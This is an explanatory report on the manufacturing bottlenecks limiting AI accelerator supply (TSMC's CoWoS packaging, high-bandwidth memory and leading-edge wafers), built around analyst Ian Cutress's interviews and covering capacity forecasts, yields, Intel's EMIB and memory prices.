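# Ian Cutress on the supply limits of AI chips: advanced packaging, memory and leading-edge wafers

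## Who Ian Cutress is and what goes into an AI accelerator

Ian Cutress is a British semiconductor analyst. He explains how companies design and make chips, in a newsletter called More Than Moore and on a YouTube channel called TechTechPotato. He regularly covers AI accelerators, which are processors that train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Accelerators have been scarce since 2023 because of three main manufacturing bottlenecks. The first is advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon so closely that they work almost as one chip. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. The third is the capacity to make the processors themselves. They come from the newest production lines at very few factories, mainly those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also does most of the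 packaging. Cutress was asking chip companies about packaging by 2020, more than two years before the AI boom brought it into the news.

### Career and outlets

Cutress came to hardware as a chemistry student through competitive overclocking, in which people run processors far beyond their rated speed to set record scores. An editor at the technology site AnandTech suggested him as a freelancer in 2010, as Cutress (2022) recalled in *From There to Here, and Beyond*, his farewell to the site. He reviewed motherboards for five years from early 2011, later became Senior CPU Editor, and left on 18 February 2022. During those years he also finished a doctorate in computational chemistry at Oxford, for which he used early Nvidia GPUs, according to his speaker biography for the RAISE Summit conference.

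He founded More Than Moore the same year. It is mainly an analyst firm that advises chip companies on strategy and technology, and it also publishes the newsletter. The name plays on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. "More than Moore" is the industry's phrase for gains that don't come from smaller transistors, and packaging is the main example. In his farewell, Cutress wrote that the industry was "on the cusp of finding out how we need More Than Moore's Law".

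The YouTube channel has three regular shows. LunarCrush, a site that tracks social media, has copied their descriptions. Ian Interviews is a numbered series of long conversations, mostly with executives and chip architects. The Tech Poutine is a news discussion with George Cozma of the site Chips and Cheese. The AI Hardware Show, with Sally Ward-Foxton of the trade paper EE Times, covers AI chips company by company. Cutress also makes short explainers. Two from May 2021 are directly relevant to this report, one on why wafers are round and processors square, and the other on what TSMC charges for a wafer.

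His evidence comes from interviews, conferences, factory visits and earnings calls. In interviews, executives give him their own account in words they choose. Conferences such as Hot Chips give him engineering detail, often with a briefing beforehand; he travelled more than 200,000 miles in 2019 alone. Factory visits let him see the equipment but tell him little about how much of it is running. He reported from Intel's D1X plant in one of his last AnandTech articles, dated February 2022 in a listing beside *Interview with Intel's Raja Koduri* (Cutress, 2022), and in April 2024 he published a film of a new lithography machine at Intel's Oregon site. Earnings calls are the driest source but probably the best on supply, since executives answer to investors for what they say about capacity and spending.

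### Two early questions about packaging

In October 2020 AMD was about to launch a new desktop processor, and its staff asked AnandTech whether it had questions for Mark Papermaster, the chief technology officer. Most of the questions Cutress (2020) asked him in *AMD Zen 3* were about that processor, but one was about packaging. TSMC had just grouped its packaging methods under the brand 3DFabric, and Cutress noted that AMD already used a "simple" form of CoWoS in some products. CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) is the TSMC method that now holds most AI accelerators together. He asked how AMD was thinking about the more ambitious options, such as stacking chips on top of one another.

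Papermaster answered in general terms, saying that AMD worked closely with its manufacturing partners and that packaging was entering a new era of innovation. The exchange didn't cover supply, but it shows that Cutress knew CoWoS by name and by variant in 2020 and regarded it as a design choice that would shape future products.

Eight months later, in *An AnandTech Interview with TSMC*, Cutress (2021) asked about packaging capacity. He interviewed Kevin Zhang, the company's senior vice president for business development, and Maria Marced, the head of its European arm. TSMC was building a fifth packaging plant, at Chunan in Taiwan, which by Cutress's figures would hold over half of the company's packaging capacity. He asked whether it was wise to put so much in one area, and how outsiders should measure such a plant, given that the industry measures ordinary chip factories in wafers per month.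 Zhang would not give a capacity number. He said that the volume depended on each product's configuration, and that TSMC might one day count finished parts instead.

Cutress then asked about bottlenecks. Some of his readers blamed the chip shortage of the time on wafer output, others on packaging. He said he did not necessarily want to ask which was worse, only what TSMC could do to get orders out faster. Zhang responded about design rather than throughput, saying the aim was to find the best combination of all the pieces across the whole system.

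The 2021 shortage affected all kinds of chips, including those used in cars, and Cutress did not predict that AI would exhaust the supply of CoWoS. But he asked the right question, which was whether wafers or packaging limited supply, and he noticed that nobody outside TSMC could measure packaging capacity.

### Access, sponsors and clients

AMD invited the questions for its interview. TSMC offered AnandTech a thirty-minute interview and asked it to keep to technology and TSMC's recent announcements, and to leave out global politics. Cutress told his readers this in both cases, but TSMC's terms still matter because where chip factories are built is a political question as well as a technical one.

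Cutress can test a processor without the manufacturer's cooperation. In 2021 he reviewed an Intel chip before its official launch, using one that AnandTech had bought in a shop. He has no similar way to check a packaging line, so when he reports TSMC's capacity he relies on what TSMC chose to tell him, and a supplier has reasons to stress how fast it is expanding.

Cutress also has financial ties to the industry. He names the cloud host Linode, the processor designer SiFive and two AI chip start-ups, Untether and Tenstorrent, as sponsors in his video descriptions on LunarCrush. In spring 2023, each start-up sponsored an episode of The AI Hardware Show that also covered its own products. In Tenstorrent's episode, the advertisement comes directly before the segment on the company's chip. The title of a video about a Lattice Semiconductor chip includes the words "White Paper Video". Other descriptions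 state that the video is not sponsored. In December 2020, he published a film about how reviewers and manufacturers deal with each other, including through advertising.

None of those four sponsors sells wafers, HBM or CoWoS packaging, so Cutress's consulting work deserves more attention. His RAISE Summit biography lists Intel, AMD, IBM, Qualcomm, Tenstorrent and the optical-link company Ayar Labs as clients, and TSMC among the companies for which More Than Moore has created content. The list includes neither Nvidia nor any maker of HBM. Cutress also advises institutional investors. He sometimes mentions such ties on air. In his *TSMC Technology Interview* (2024), a second conversation with Zhang, he said before asking about optical links that he had recently taken on an optical company as a customer.

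Even so, Cutress does not simply repeat what companies say. When Will Smith of PCWorld asked him in 2024 whether Moore's law was dead, he said no and told viewers not to believe everything that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says. It is reasonable to attribute the figures in his interviews to the interviewee's company and the choice of questions to Cutress.

His colleagues' work also needs to be distinguished from his. The newsletter directory Reletter lists Cutress, Ryan Smith and Gavin Bonshor, all formerly of AnandTech, as the writers of *More Than Moore*. Smith, once AnandTech's editor-in-chief, has since become managing editor of ServeTheHome, which announced the appointment in *Welcoming Ryan Smith as the New Managing Editor at STH*. In June 2025, the front page of *More Than Moore* included a piece on AMD's newest AI systems and a report on Nvidia's results by Smith alone,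 and the next Nvidia report by Smith and Cutress together. A year earlier, nearly all the articles in its archive were by Cutress, and one was by Cozma. Articles AnandTech published after Cutress left could also be mistaken for his. Shilov (2024), *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, appeared there more than two years after his departure.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia's H200, on sale since 2024, is a convenient example of an accelerator because it has a single processor die. Nvidia designs it but owns no chip factory, so TSMC makes it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies.

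TSMC starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. Its machines build transistors and then wiring on the surface, layer by layer. The generation of technology they use is called the process node. Node names such as 5 nm and 3 nm once referred to a dimension on the chip but are now little more than labels. The newest nodes are called "leading-edge". In the *TSMC Technology Interview*, Zhang said energy efficiency improves by over 30% from one major node to the next. Smaller upgrades between major nodes let customers reuse much of a design. The H200 uses the 5 nm family, as did nearly every AI accelerator in 2024, according to Zhang.

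A lithography machine prints the pattern for each layer by projecting the image of a patterned plate, the reticle, onto one rectangle of the wafer at a time. The rectangle can measure at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, which Zhang rounds to 800. An ordinary die, the piece of silicon that TSMC cuts from the finished wafer, cannot exceed this size, which is called the reticle limit. The H200's die measures 814 square millimetres, so Nvidia had almost no room left to make it larger.

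A standard approximation gives the number of dies on a wafer of diameter d, for a die of area S:

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. With d at 300 mm and S at 800 square millimetres, N is about 65.

Some of the 65 will be faulty. The share that work is the yield, and it falls steeply as dies get bigger. If defects land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a die of area A escapes all of them with probability e^(−AD). Suppose that D is 0.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. A die of 8 square centimetres then has a 45% chance of being clean, and the wafer gives about 29 perfect ones. Dies of 1 square centimetre have a 90% chance, and the same wafer gives about 580. Eight of those have the area of one large die, so the second wafer contains enough good silicon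 for 72 processors. (The real gap is narrower, because designers of large chips include spare circuits and switch off the faulty ones.)

Cutress had this trade-off in mind when he asked Papermaster about chiplets, the small dies from which AMD assembles its processors. He mentioned their high yield and contrasted them with the single dies of more than 600 square millimetres that other TSMC customers were ordering. But chiplets have to be joined together, which moves part of the burden from the wafer factory to the packaging line.

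Even the H200, which has only one processor die, needs advanced packaging because of its memory. In a CoWoS package, the die sits beside six stacks of HBM on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that connects them. In *Why Advanced Packaging is the New Frontier of the AI Era*, the writer damnang2 says the processor can read the 141 gigabytes of memory at 4.8 terabytes per second because the memory is only millimetres away. AMD's MI455X, from 2026, combines 12 compute and input/output dies with 12 HBM stacks, which provide 432 gigabytes of memory at 19.6 terabytes per second.

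Packages have their own yield, and a failed package is expensive because a working processor and several working memory stacks may be thrown away with it. This is why Papermaster spoke of "known good dies", which have passed their tests before packaging. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported in 2026 that yields on TSMC's largest CoWoS packages in volume production were consistently above 98%. Those packages are 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 square millimetres.

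The last step is installing the accelerators in a server. A typical H200 server holds eight, along with conventional processors, network equipment, power supplies and cooling. Any of these can also run short, but the three inputs to the package come first because an accelerator can't be made without them.

An accelerator needs all three in fixed proportions. Suppose that in one month the factories deliver 30,000 good processor dies and 150,000 HBM stacks, and the packaging lines can assemble 20,000 packages. If each accelerator uses one die and six stacks, there are enough dies for 30,000 accelerators and enough memory for 25,000. Ignoring packaging failures, output is 20,000. Packaging is the binding constraint, the input that limits how many accelerators can be made, so more wafers would only add unused dies. If TSMC doubled its packaging capacity, output would rise only to 25,000, because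 memory would then be the binding constraint.

The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a real shift of this kind in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. CoWoS packaging and electrical power for data centres were in short supply in the years after ChatGPT's launch, and then, according to the firm, the limit moved to the factories that make advanced processors and memory.

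## How TSMC's CoWoS packaging works and why it ran short

CoWoS was already scarce in May 2024, when Cutress spoke with Kevin Zhang at TSMC's European symposium. In the *TSMC Technology Interview*, Cutress asked how the CoWoS expansion was going. Zhang said that the AI surge of 2023 had surprised many people, including TSMC, and that capacity was growing by about 60% while demand was still rising. Cutress wrote in his introduction to the video that TSMC packaged "the vast majority of the big AI chips" and that the pressure on the company had only increased. Daniel Nenni's forum post *Q&A With TSMC on Next-Gen Foundry* reproduces that introduction.

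Several of Cutress's other packaging questions were about size. When Zhang said that packages would soon hold 12 HBM stacks, Cutress replied that he kept hearing people want more. He also asked whether TSMC's expansion outside Asia would include packaging. He offered no forecast of his own in the exchange on CoWoS. The evidence for what happened next comes mainly from TSMC, the Taiwanese trade press and market analysts.

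### From interposer to finished package

The name gives the order of work: chips go onto a wafer, and pieces of that wafer go onto a substrate.

In the original version, TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer. It etches deep, narrow holes and fills them with copper to make through-silicon vias, which will carry power and signals from one face to the other. It then builds several layers of fine copper wiring on top. This wafer will become the interposers. It has no transistors, so TSMC can make it with much older equipment than a processor needs.

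Next, TSMC places tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on the wafer, each on thousands of solder bumps a few tens of micrometres apart. Heat melts the solder, and resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place. TSMC then grinds the back of the wafer until the copper vias show, adds larger bumps there, and saws the wafer into separate modules.

Each module goes onto a substrate, a laminated board that spreads the connections out to the wider spacing of an ordinary circuit board. The module then gets a lid or stiffening frame and goes through final electrical tests.

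In a tutorial for the Hot Chips conference, TSMC (2021) classed CoWoS as "chip last", meaning that the wiring is made before the dies are attached. TSMC can therefore inspect an interposer, and reject it if it is bad, before putting valuable dies on it. In the same tutorial, TSMC divided CoWoS into three versions according to what carries the wiring.

CoWoS-S uses the silicon interposer just described. An interposer bigger than the reticle limit needs several exposures stitched together, and a large, thin slab of silicon warps and cracks easily. According to TechPowerUp, the 2016 version measured 1.5 times the reticle limit and held four HBM stacks, and by 2025 CoWoS-S had reached 3.3 times the limit and eight stacks.

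CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with a redistribution layer, made of layers of polymer and copper, which is more flexible but has coarser wiring. TechPowerUp lists the same 3.3-reticle limit for CoWoS-R.

CoWoS-L also uses a redistribution layer, with small silicon bridges embedded where neighbouring dies need dense connections. Because it doesn't depend on a single large piece of silicon, it can be made larger. Zhang told Cutress in 2024 that TSMC would reach 4.5 reticles within two years, and by 2026 the company was mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages. TSMC plans a 14-reticle package for 2028, with around ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026).

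### The cost of a failed package

A failed package wastes the good dies and memory inside it, because removing and reusing parts is impractical once the resin has set.

The risk rises with the number of parts. If each die or stack bonds correctly 99.5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, a package with seven parts, like the H200, succeeds 97% of the time. One with 24 parts, like AMD's MI455X, succeeds 89% of the time. For the larger package to succeed 98% of the time, each bond would have to work 99.92% of the time.

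At a 98% yield, the manufacturer throws away one set of parts for every 49 good packages; at 90%, it's one for every nine. Futurum's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026) estimates that packaging can make up as much as 42.7% of an accelerator's parts cost when packaging losses are high, more than either the memory or the processor dies. The report is about Intel's packaging business, which competes with TSMC's, and the figure describes a bad case rather than a typical one.

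### Why more wafers do not mean as many more accelerators

The industry counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and the number of packages on each wafer has been falling as interposers have grown. The approximation for counting dies also works for interposers. It divides the wafer's area by the interposer's and subtracts a correction for the edge. For an interposer of about 1,290 square millimetres, or 1.5 reticles, that is 54.8 minus 18.6, or roughly 36 per wafer. For one of about 2,700 square millimetres, a little over three reticles, it is 26.2 minus 12.8, or roughly 13. TSMC would need 2.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of packages with the larger interposer.

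The formula is rough for rectangles this large, and its counts are too low. A four-by-four grid of 52 mm squares fits inside a 300 mm circle, so the true count for the 2,700 square millimetre interposer is nearer 16. For a 5.5-reticle interposer, the formula gives five and a three-by-three grid gives nine. By either method, fewer interposers fit on a wafer as they get larger.

Suppose that TSMC had made only three-reticle packages in 2024 and only 5.5-reticle packages at the end of 2026. By the estimates below, its wafer capacity rose about fourfold in that time. Based on the grid counts, its output of packages would have slightly more than doubled. Each larger package holds more silicon and does more computing, which partly makes up for the slower growth in number. But anyone who assumes that accelerator output grows as fast as wafer capacity will overestimate how many accelerators reach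 the market.

### Forecasts of relief, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told the newspaper Nikkei that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC was trying to support about 80% of its customers' needs and that the expansion should ease the problem in a year and a half, which would have been March 2025. AnandTech reported his remarks in *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*, and TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) covered the same forecast.

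TSMC kept raising its plans for CoWoS capacity. In 2023 it promised to more than double capacity by the end of 2024, yet in May 2024 Shilov described TSMC as barely meeting demand. He reported that it then planned to grow capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026. That October, TSMC told investors that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and that demand would still exceed it, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024).

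The shortage continued past March 2025. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said on the earnings call for the third quarter of that year that the company's AI-related capacity was about three times short of demand (Tom's Hardware). He was referring to wafers and packaging together. In April 2026, Charlene Chen's *CoWoS capacity emerges as AI bottleneck* put the growth of TSMC's advanced packaging at 80% a year and called the shortage severe. Wei still described CoWoS as "extremely tight" in July, according to Wang's (2026) report on that month's earnings call.

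A month later Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, was more hopeful. He told a conference that TSMC had nearly doubled CoWoS capacity in each of the past three years and now ran ten advanced packaging plants. "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close," he said, according to TrendForce. Almost three years had passed since Liu predicted that relief would take half that long. In mid-September Monica Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) that CoWoS was still in short supply.

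TSMC refused to give Cutress a capacity figure in 2021, and published figures still come largely from its suppliers. The table's figures for 2024 to 2027 are equipment makers' estimates, which the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes published and the Chinese financial site Eastmoney repeated in *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The 2028 figure is from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

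| Date | CoWoS capacity, wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | a little over 30,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000 |
| End of 2026 | over 130,000 (original plan: 110,000) |
| 2027 | about 200,000 (a minimum target) |
| 2028 | 260,000 (planned) |

Growth of 60% a year from 35,000 wafers in 2024 would have brought TSMC to about 90,000 by the end of 2026, but it is on course for over 130,000. Liu's forecast failed because demand grew faster than he expected and larger packages took up part of each expansion, not because TSMC fell behind its own plans.

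TSMC also can't respond quickly when orders jump. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months from order to delivery, according to Eastmoney. In July 2026 the suppliers were still waiting to learn how TSMC would divide its 2027 orders, and worried they couldn't deliver on time.

### Who gets the capacity

While CoWoS capacity is short, a chip designer's output depends on how much TSMC allots it. Nvidia has had the largest share. It secured over 70% of TSMC's 2025 CoWoS-L capacity for its Blackwell GPUs, according to an Economic Daily News report included in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. The report followed rumours that Nvidia was about to cut its orders.

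According to Tom's Hardware, TrendForce reported in December 2025 that Google had cut its 2026 TPU target by a million units because its packaging allocation was limited. This is probably the clearest evidence that packaging limited the number of finished accelerators, since Google had strong reason to build more.

Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall somewhat, as AI agents raise demand for processors. Because total capacity is growing so fast, Nvidia could still receive more wafers than before, even with a smaller share.

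### Were the lines really full?

A report in August 2025 put CoWoS utilisation at about 60%. That seems to contradict the idea of a shortage, because it would mean that two-fifths of the equipment was idle.

A machine-written summary published with an online transcript of Cutress's interview with Zhang also gives CoWoS utilisation as about 60%, but this is a mistake. In the transcript, Zhang is talking about the growth of capacity. Readers can disregard the utilisation figure where it is attributed to Zhang, but the summary's mistake doesn't disprove the August report.

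Wei's comments that autumn and TrendForce's finding in December that both CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L were fully booked suggest otherwise, but they don't quite settle the question, because bookings and utilisation measure different things. A customer can reserve a line that then sits idle until processor dies or HBM arrive. New lines also count as capacity before they have passed the customer's qualification tests, and TSMC was adding lines very quickly in 2025. Average utilisation could therefore have been 60% for a few months even though no customer could buy more capacity.

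Packaging was the binding constraint in those months if the idle lines were waiting for qualification, but not if they were waiting for dies or memory. The utilisation figure alone can't show which was the case. Google's reduced target and the later statements by Wei and He make a real packaging shortage the much more likely explanation for late 2025 and most of 2026, but they are weaker evidence about the summer of 2025.

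### Outside assemblers

The quickest way to add capacity is to use companies that already package chips. TSMC has begun passing orders to Taiwanese firms such as ASE because its own lines are full, according to Muhammad Zuhair of the site Wccftech. The later steps are easier to hand over than the earlier bonding of dies to the interposer, which demands the most precision.

Some of these firms also have their own methods. In a survey of the packaging market, TrendForce (2026) described packages sold by both ASE and its affiliate SPIL that have silicon bridges inside a redistribution layer. These packages are similar in structure to CoWoS-L. AsiaAI.FYI reported that Nvidia and the large cloud companies were also turning to the American assembler Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC.

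Amkor also matters to the question of where chips are packaged, which Cutress raised in 2021 and again in 2024. In 2024, Zhang answered that TSMC was evaluating packaging in the United States and working with partners there. More than two years later, it is still unclear how much of the output of TSMC's Arizona factories can be packaged locally and how much must be sent to Taiwan.

### Intel's EMIB

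Intel's Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges where two dies meet. The rest of the wiring runs through ordinary substrate layers. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds through-silicon vias to the bridges to improve power delivery.

Small bridges waste much less of a round wafer than large interposers do. Futurum's report on Intel puts wafer use at about 90% for EMIB and 60% for an eight-reticle interposer. These figures favour Intel, but geometry supports the 60% figure, since six square interposers of that size just fit on a 300 mm wafer and cover 58% of it. Converge Digest reported that Intel expects to support packages of more than 12 reticles by 2028, a little behind TSMC's plan for 14.

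Google is the most important customer for Intel's EMIB so far. In July 2026, Shilov wrote in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* that Google had reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for its ninth-generation TPU. A month later, Jay Liu's *Google, MediaTek embrace advanced packaging diversification* described the choice as confirmed. SemiAnalysis calls EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages.

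The doubt about EMIB-T is over its yield. TrendForce reported that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo regarded a 90% yield in validation tests as a good sign, but warned that getting from 90% to 98% would be far harder than reaching 90% had been. That improvement would reduce the share of sets of parts scrapped from one in ten to one in fifty.

TSMC's Wei said in July that he welcomed competitors who could package chips to customers' needs, and his remarks suggested that tight packaging had already limited customers' growth somewhat, according to Jay Liu's *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases* (2026). He has a commercial reason to welcome them. TrendForce noted that TSMC's packaging has lagged behind its wafer output, so a rival that packages more dies lets TSMC sell more wafers. But two weeks after Wei spoke, Charlene Chen reported in *TSMC reportedly develops EMIB-like packaging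 to counter Intel* (2026) that TSMC was developing a bridge technology modelled on EMIB to compete with Intel.

### Panels instead of wafers

Another remedy is to replace round wafers with rectangular panels, which rectangular interposers fill with little waste. TSMC would do this in CoPoS (Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate). A square panel 300 mm on a side, a size chosen only for comparison, would hold nine eight-reticle interposers instead of the six that fit on a round wafer, and larger panels would do better still.

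CoPoS will not help soon. In *Too Important to Ignore* (2025), Futurum expected a pilot line in 2026 and mass production around 2029. TSMC has since said that panels will not replace CoWoS any time soon for the largest AI processors, as Shilov reported in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* (2026). Until then, TSMC has to meet demand mostly by building more wafer lines of the existing type.

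### Reports of yield trouble in 2026

In August 2026 the trade paper EE Times reported that TSMC was having trouble joining accelerators to HBM, and that Intel could win customers as a result. Design & Reuse reprinted the opening of the article under the title *TSMC's HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*. Neil Shah, a co-founder of Counterpoint Research, blamed the silicon interposers for "yield risk, capacity constraints and high scrap costs".

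But yields for 5.5-reticle packages were above 98%, and 99% in some cases, according to Jun He's figures, announced earlier that month. These are TSMC's own figures, but they are for a defined product, whereas Shah's quoted remarks describe a risk and include no yield figure. Both accounts can be true, because scrap is expensive even at a 98% yield when each package holds a dozen memory stacks, and a good yield at 5.5 reticles doesn't guarantee one at 14. Still, as of August, poor yield does not seem to have been a large cause of the shortage.

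Jun He said the packaging process could become harder to control as materials run short, because buyers turn to several suppliers whose products differ slightly in how they bend and expand with heat. He expected supplies of ABF substrates, named after the insulating film between their wiring layers, to be tight for the next few years. That shortage would affect EMIB too, because its bridges sit inside a substrate. The other bottleneck he named was memory, which all these packaging methods need.

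## High-bandwidth memory and its three suppliers

SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. On 30 June 2026 Cutress published *Q&A with Micron’s VP and GM of Memory*, an interview with Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products. Cutress wrote in his introduction that memory was "no longer a commodity part of the bill of materials" and that the largest companies now compete for it as they do for processors. The market also felt different to him from earlier cycles, when makers built too much and prices then collapsed.

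Cutress first asked whether this was just another cycle, and Vaidyanathan said nobody would know for three years. Cutress then asked what had changed in the fourth quarter of 2025, when buyers suddenly noticed that memory wasn't a commodity any more. Vaidyanathan gave two reasons. AI had become cheaper to run, so people used far more of it, which Cutress compared to Jevons paradox. Companies that had spent heavily on accelerators had also bought too little of the supporting computing equipment. Micron profits when buyers believe demand will last, so Vaidyanathan's refusal to rule out a cycle is more informative than his account of strong demand.

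Cutress also asked about HBM4, which began to replace HBM3E in 2026 and, he said, brought different constraints. He suggested that JEDEC, which sets memory standards, might be too slow for the market, since Nvidia asks for parts faster than the standard. Vaidyanathan replied that other customers do too, and that each generation of HBM takes longer to manufacture.

### Why accelerators need HBM

An accelerator can do arithmetic much faster than memory can supply the numbers. Nvidia's H200 performs up to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 4.8 trillion bytes a second from its memory. To compute at full speed, it has to do about 200 operations for each byte it reads.

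A language model writing for a single user falls far short of that. In a simplified calculation, the processor must read every weight (the numbers set in training) to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each weight takes two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the processor does one operation per byte. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. If the weights filled the H200's 141 gigabytes of memory, reading them once would take 29 milliseconds, and the user would get at most 34 tokens a second however fast the processor was.

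Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so a single pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. But the processor must also store and read each user's conversation separately. Long conversations bring the bottleneck back, and they use up memory capacity as well as bandwidth.

HBM is fast mainly because it has many data connections. An HBM3E stack has 1,024, each carrying up to 9.6 gigabits a second, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. An HBM4 stack has 2,048. JEDEC's standard specifies 8 gigabits a second per connection, but Micron runs its version at more than 11, which gives over 2.8 terabytes a second, according to Borecraft's *Micron is selling every tier of AI memory at once*. Sebastien Naji of the investment bank William Blair estimates that a module of DDR5, the ordinary memory in PCs and servers, delivers only 0.05 to 0.1 terabytes a second.

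Even so, HBM bandwidth is growing more slowly than accelerators' arithmetic speed. Micron told the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that arithmetic speed roughly triples every two years, while bandwidth less than doubles (ServeTheHome, 2026). At those rates, arithmetic speed would grow ninefold in four years and bandwidth less than fourfold.

### Making a stack

The maker first produces a wafer of DRAM dies, which store each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. It adds through-silicon vias, like those in TSMC's interposers, and solder bumps. It then grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, tests the dies and cuts them apart. It stacks 8, 12 or 16 of them on a base die, whose circuits connect the stack to the processor. It runs more tests on the finished stack, because nobody can replace it once TSMC has bonded it into a package.

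Making the vias is the main extra step in turning ordinary DRAM wafers into HBM wafers, so the industry measures HBM capacity by how many wafers it can put through that step, as SemiAnalysis explains.

The three makers have joined the dies in two ways. SK hynix heats the whole stack to melt the solder, then fills the gaps with a liquid resin that hardens (moulded underfill). Samsung and Micron have put a non-conductive film between the dies and pressed each one down with heat, so that the solder melts and the film flows around the bumps. According to SemiAnalysis, SK hynix's method is more productive and its resin carries heat away better. But the pressing in the film method helps keep thin dies flat, which matters more as stacks get taller.

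Taller stacks are also harder to make without a fault. As an illustration, if each added layer succeeded 99% of the time, a stack of n layers would work with probability 0.99ⁿ.

| Layers | Stacks that work | DRAM dies used per working stack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 8.7 |
| 12 | 89% | 13.5 |
| 16 | 85% | 18.8 |

Real yields can be much lower. *What Comes After HBM* (Morehead, 2026) puts yields on 12-layer HBM3E as low as 75%. If bonding failures caused all the losses, each layer would bond successfully 97.6% of the time, and a 16-layer stack with the same success rate per layer would work only 68% of the time.

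### How HBM made ordinary memory scarce

HBM takes roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, according to TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026). Micron put the ratio at three and said it was growing with each generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. HBM needs more wafers because its vias and wide interface take up die area that could otherwise store data, and because every failed stack wastes working dies.

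Suppose a maker moves half its wafers from DDR5 to HBM, and each wafer it moves carries a third as many bits as before. Its DDR5 output halves, and its total bit output falls by a third even though every line is still running. SK hynix may be close to this case, since Naji estimates that it gives more than half of its DRAM wafers to HBM.

Prices started to climb in autumn 2025, when cloud companies and AI developers set their data-centre budgets for the following year. DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks of supply in July to three weeks in early December, according to *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026). That month, a TrendForce analyst said that demand exceeded supply by 10% and that manufacturers were paying 50% more than in the previous quarter (WYSU, 2025). A 10% gap can raise prices this much because servers and laptops don't work without memory, so buyers will pay a lot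 rather than stop production.

In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by another 93% to 98%. The consultancy IntuitionLabs, which cites TrendForce for that figure, also reports that industry revenue rose by 81% to $97 billion. Since revenue grew no faster than prices, makers were probably selling about as much memory as before at nearly twice the price.

Reports of price rises differ widely, partly because some refer to long-term contracts and others to the spot market, where buyers without contracts pay the going rate. According to IntuitionLabs, on 4 September 2026 a 36-gigabyte HBM3E unit cost about $2,100 on the spot market, compared with a reported $300 to $400 under a long-term contract.

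PC and phone makers have to compete with data centres for the remaining memory. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would wind down Crucial, its consumer brand, to supply larger customers. Fortune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the shortage was also straining carmakers and healthcare companies. Sean (2026) reported in *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supply even at those prices.

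Some PC buyers are already leaving the market. Roach (2026) reports in *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* that Mark Papermaster, the AMD executive whom Cutress asked about packaging in 2020, expects AMD's PC revenue to decline over the next year. Papermaster sees one benefit, more memory for servers. This will help HBM supply only where memory makers also have spare equipment for vias and stacking.

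High DRAM prices may have weakened the incentive to make HBM. Naji estimated HBM's gross margin at 55% to 65%, compared with 25% to 45% for DRAM historically. But Micron has since reported 87% across the whole company, which suggests that ordinary DRAM now earns margins at least as high as HBM's. *The Memory Misread*, an essay for investors, discusses reports that SK hynix was slowing its move to HBM4, which the market took as a sign of weaker AI demand. A better return on ordinary DRAM would explain the slowdown equally well.

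### SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix still leads, but Samsung is catching up quickly. Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* that Samsung's share of HBM revenue reached 33% in the second quarter of 2026. All the shares in the table come from the research firm Counterpoint, as reported in Korean by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
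|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue share, first quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| HBM revenue share, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
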